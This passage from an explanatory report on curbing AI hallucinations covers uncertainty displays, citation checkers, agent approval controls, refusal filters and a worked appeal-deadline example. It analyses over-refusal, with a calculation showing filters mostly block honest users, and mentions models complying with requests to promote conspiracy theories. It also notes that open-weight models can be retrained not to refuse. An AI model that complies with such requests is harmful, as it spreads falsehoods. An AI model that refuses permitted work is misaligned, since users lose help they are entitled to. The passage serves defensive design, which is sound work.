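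Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) found such an effect in people's behaviour in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave 192 participants eight hard medical questions with GPT-4o-mini's answers, four of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw uncertainty shown as a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words. Participants could search the web and open the links provided.

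| Display | Effect compared with no display |
|---|---|
| Whole answer | Less confidence in one's own answer |
| Each reasoning step | Less confidence in one's own answer, and less outside checking |
| Individual words | More agreement with the model |

None of the displays reliably made participants more accurate. Word-level shading may have backfired because it reflects how likely the model was to choose each word, which can be low for one of two synonyms in a true sentence and high for a false dose. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately didn't select answers for the quality of their uncertainty scores, because current models are often overconfident when wrong. The study therefore tested displays that developers could build now, and better scores might have produced better results.

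Small differences in wording matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. Warren and colleagues cite another, in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations, notes that making users stop and think can curb overreliance but requires effort from them. A company whose customers expect quick answers may be reluctant to demand that effort.

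### Checking that a source exists

Looking up a reference after the model has written it takes little effort, and scientific conferences already do it. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for citation checkers, the company GPTZero audited the 4,841 papers that had passed peer review for the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference and found invented citations in 53. Another conference, ICLR, ran an automatic checker on its 2026 submissions and rejected papers with confirmed invented citations, but it also reported a significant rate of false alarms.

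*Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) cites an audit by Russinovich and colleagues, which found that about one in twenty papers from NeurIPS and the USENIX Security conference in 2025 had at least two references that were probably invented. GPTZero's count was lower, at about one in ninety. The audits covered different papers and used different standards, but which references count as "probably invented" evidently depends a good deal on the checker. Russinovich and colleagues' check cost a few cents per paper. A real work that databases index poorly can get the same score as an invented one.

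İlter recommends that journals and conferences check references automatically, even though İlter's own software raised hundreds of false alarms. İlter advises them to read references from a paper's source files where possible, and to check a sample of the alarms by hand before reporting a rate.

A checker also needs a rule for what counts as a match. *CiteAudit* (2026) uses a strict one:

score = T × A × U × V × Y

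The five letters stand for the title, authors, web address or identifier, venue and year. Each is 1 if it matches the database record and 0 if it doesn't. A single mismatch makes the score 0 and the citation "fake", even if the paper is real and only the year is wrong. The formula doesn't check whether the paper supports the claim it is cited for, so a real paper on an unrelated topic passes if its details are correct.

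*MuninAI* (2026), which describes an AI system for research groups, credits a tool called CiteTracer with distinguishing whether a source exists from whether it supports the claim. Support is much harder to check automatically. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, list eight ways a legal answer can fail, only one of which is that the source doesn't exist. A real judgment may come from the wrong jurisdiction, a later court may have overruled it, or the quoted passage may come from a judge who dissented. A language model can compare the claim with the source, but Taranukhin and Shwartz warn that models used this way share the failures they are supposed to detect. They want experts to confirm the claims that carry the most risk.

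The existence of a software package is weak evidence that it is safe to install, because attackers register package names that language models have made up, a practice called slopsquatting. A company can avoid this problem by letting its coding tools install only packages it has approved.

### Human review, warnings and training

OWASP recommends human review of critical information, with reviewers trained to avoid overreliance. The field evidence comes mostly from cases where review failed. Peer reviewers missed the invented citations at NeurIPS, and *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* notes that prominent law firms were still filing hallucinated material in April 2026. But errors that reviewers catch rarely become public, so these cases can't show what share of errors review removes.

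People are less reliable than a database lookup for catching invented citations. A reviewer reading a forty-page brief is likely to concentrate on the argument, and an invented case looks like any other. It makes more sense to have software confirm that the sources exist and let the reviewer check whether they support the argument. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) takes a similar approach by pointing out omissions and unsupported claims to the reviewer.

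Nearly all chatbots already carry a warning that they can make mistakes, but as Villavicencio and colleagues point out, people still accept wrong answers. The same paper cites an experiment in which disclaimers about the model's limitations did reduce excessive trust. A standing notice can't do much more than that, because it appears under every answer, right or wrong. A warning could be more useful if it named a specific weakness, for example that the assistant doesn't know about court judgments from the past month.

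The case for user training is weaker still. OWASP's entry gives no experimental support for it, and courses for lawyers have not ended invented citations, though there might have been many more without the courses. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants became warier of a bad model only when they learned the right answer after each question. This suggests that training would need to include such feedback, which a lecture about hallucination does not provide.

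### Confirming a claim before acting

A company that uses agents can prevent some harm without making the model more accurate. Suppose an agent that handles refunds claims that a customer returned a pair of shoes on 3 November. Under OWASP's Claim-Check-Act Pattern, the agent can only submit the claim to a separate program, which looks up the return in the warehouse records and pays if it finds a match. If the warehouse records are right, the company won't pay for a hallucinated return.

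The pattern depends on the check being independent of the model. Infosecurity Magazine summarizes OWASP's advice as making sure the model verifies claims before acting. If that means asking the same model whether it is sure, the check will pass many of the errors the model repeats consistently. A lookup in the warehouse records avoids this problem.

Some claims can't be checked against a record, so a person has to approve any action based on them. OWASP's *Input threats*, a guide to attacks on AI systems, recommends human checkpoints before irreversible steps. Approval works only if there are few requests. An employee who receives 200 a day and spends three minutes on each has ten hours of work, and will presumably start approving them unread. Requiring approval only for large or irreversible actions keeps the number of requests down. The guide also recommends cumulative limits, such as a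 cap on the total an agent may refund in a day, which would contain the loss when many small mistakes get through.

There is little public evidence of how well these controls work against hallucination. They resemble the long-standing company rule that the employee who requests a payment may not also approve it.

### Falsehoods that users request

None of these measures stops someone who wants to generate false text. A person who asks for a fake news report doesn't lack facts, and retrieval may even make the report more convincing by adding accurate names and dates. Conversely, *New sources of inaccuracy* notes that established remedies for misinformation, such as fact-checking and prompts to consider accuracy, often assume someone with an intention behind the message, which a hallucination lacks.

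The main defence inside the model is refusal training, but its results vary widely. GPT-5.2 mostly resisted instructions to promote conspiracy theories, while three competing models usually complied. A developer can also build in an instruction to use only true claims.

Filters are separate programs that check a request before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user. An input filter can catch an openly deceptive request but will pass one that looks innocent, such as a request to paraphrase a false paragraph. An output filter checks the finished text, but it can't tell whether a fake report is for a novel, a class on propaganda or a smear campaign, because the words may be the same in each case.

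Refusals and filters also block honest users. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million requests are for text meant to deceive, and that a filter blocks 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It blocks 900 deceptive requests and 9,990 honest ones, so about 11 out of every 12 requests it blocks are honest. These numbers are invented, but honest requests do far outnumber deceptive ones, so filters have the same problem as detectors of false answers. Most of the honest users blocked would probably be novelists, historians of propaganda and fact-checkers.

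Monitoring whole accounts can reduce this problem because it doesn't depend on a single request. OWASP's guide recommends looking for high rates of denied requests and unusual sequences of actions. A propagandist who makes 50 requests would trigger the filter above about 45 times. If wrongful blocks were random, an honest user making 50 requests would have about one chance in 7,000 of triggering it five times or more. In practice, though, some honest users, such as historians of wartime propaganda, will trigger the filter repeatedly for the same innocent reason, so a person should review an account before the company suspends it. Monitoring also means storing and examining private conversations, which some users will reasonably object to.

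These measures work only while the developer or operator controls the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately has no account for the developer to suspend, and can remove the filters or retrain the model not to refuse.

### One legal question, step by step

Suppose a law firm has a research assistant that retrieves federal rules and judgments, drafts advice and can close case files. A client lost a civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs 40 days ago, and an employee asks whether the client had 30 days to appeal (a question adapted from Taranukhin and Shwartz). Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure gives 30 days in an ordinary civil case, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party, so the client has 20 days left. If the assistant applies the first rule, it will report that the deadline passed ten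 days ago, and the client may give up an appeal it could still file.

Retrieval could contribute to the mistake. If the software stores the rules in short passages, it may fetch the first rule, which closely matches the words "30 days to appeal", without the next one. Fetching all of Rule 4 would help, though the model could still accept the employee's premise.

Asking the model twice probably wouldn't reveal the error, because 30 days is the usual answer and the model may give it every time. A confidence score could be high for the same reason. Refusing all questions about deadlines would avoid the false answer but withhold information the client urgently needs. The best reply would correct the premise and explain that the longer period applies only when a federal agency is a party.

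The draft passes the citation check because Rule 4(a)(1)(A) exists and is about appeal deadlines. It may also pass a program that compares it with the rule, since the rule does give 30 days and only the conclusion about this client is false. Somebody has to compare the rule with the facts of the case. A lawyer who handles federal appeals would probably notice the agency's name, but one who sees an accurate quotation and a working link might not. Someone who uses such an assistant without a lawyer has nobody to review the draft.

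The last safeguard limits what the assistant may do. It can propose closing the file, but the software won't close it until a lawyer has confirmed the parties, the date of judgment and the rule. The draft is still wrong, but the lawyer now has to look at the fact the assistant missed.

Other errors would get through in different places. The table gives the results to expect from each check.

| Error | Asking twice | Looking up the source | Comparing the source with the case |
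|---|---|---|---|
| Invented judgment | Often catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| 30-day rule applied to a federal agency | Probably misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Real judgment that a later court overruled | Probably misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the reviewer looks up its later history |
| False statement of law without a citation | Catches it if the model varies | Has nothing to look up | Catches it if the reviewer asks for a source |
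| Forged judgment that an employee ordered | Misses it | Catches it if someone else does the lookup | Catches it if someone else reviews it |

Nobody has tested these predictions on a working assistant. Taranukhin and Shwartz ran a pilot with six questions and 18 answers, but they wrote the answers themselves and made sure the faulty ones cited real, relevant sources. The pilot shows that an answer can pass a citation check and still be wrong about the client's rights, but not how often this happens.

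The forged judgment in the last row is the only false output someone wanted. The employee could tell the assistant that the judgment is for a training exercise, and some firms use invented cases to train new lawyers, so refusing would sometimes be a mistake. If the forgery reaches a court, the opposing lawyers can look it up, as Avianca's did.
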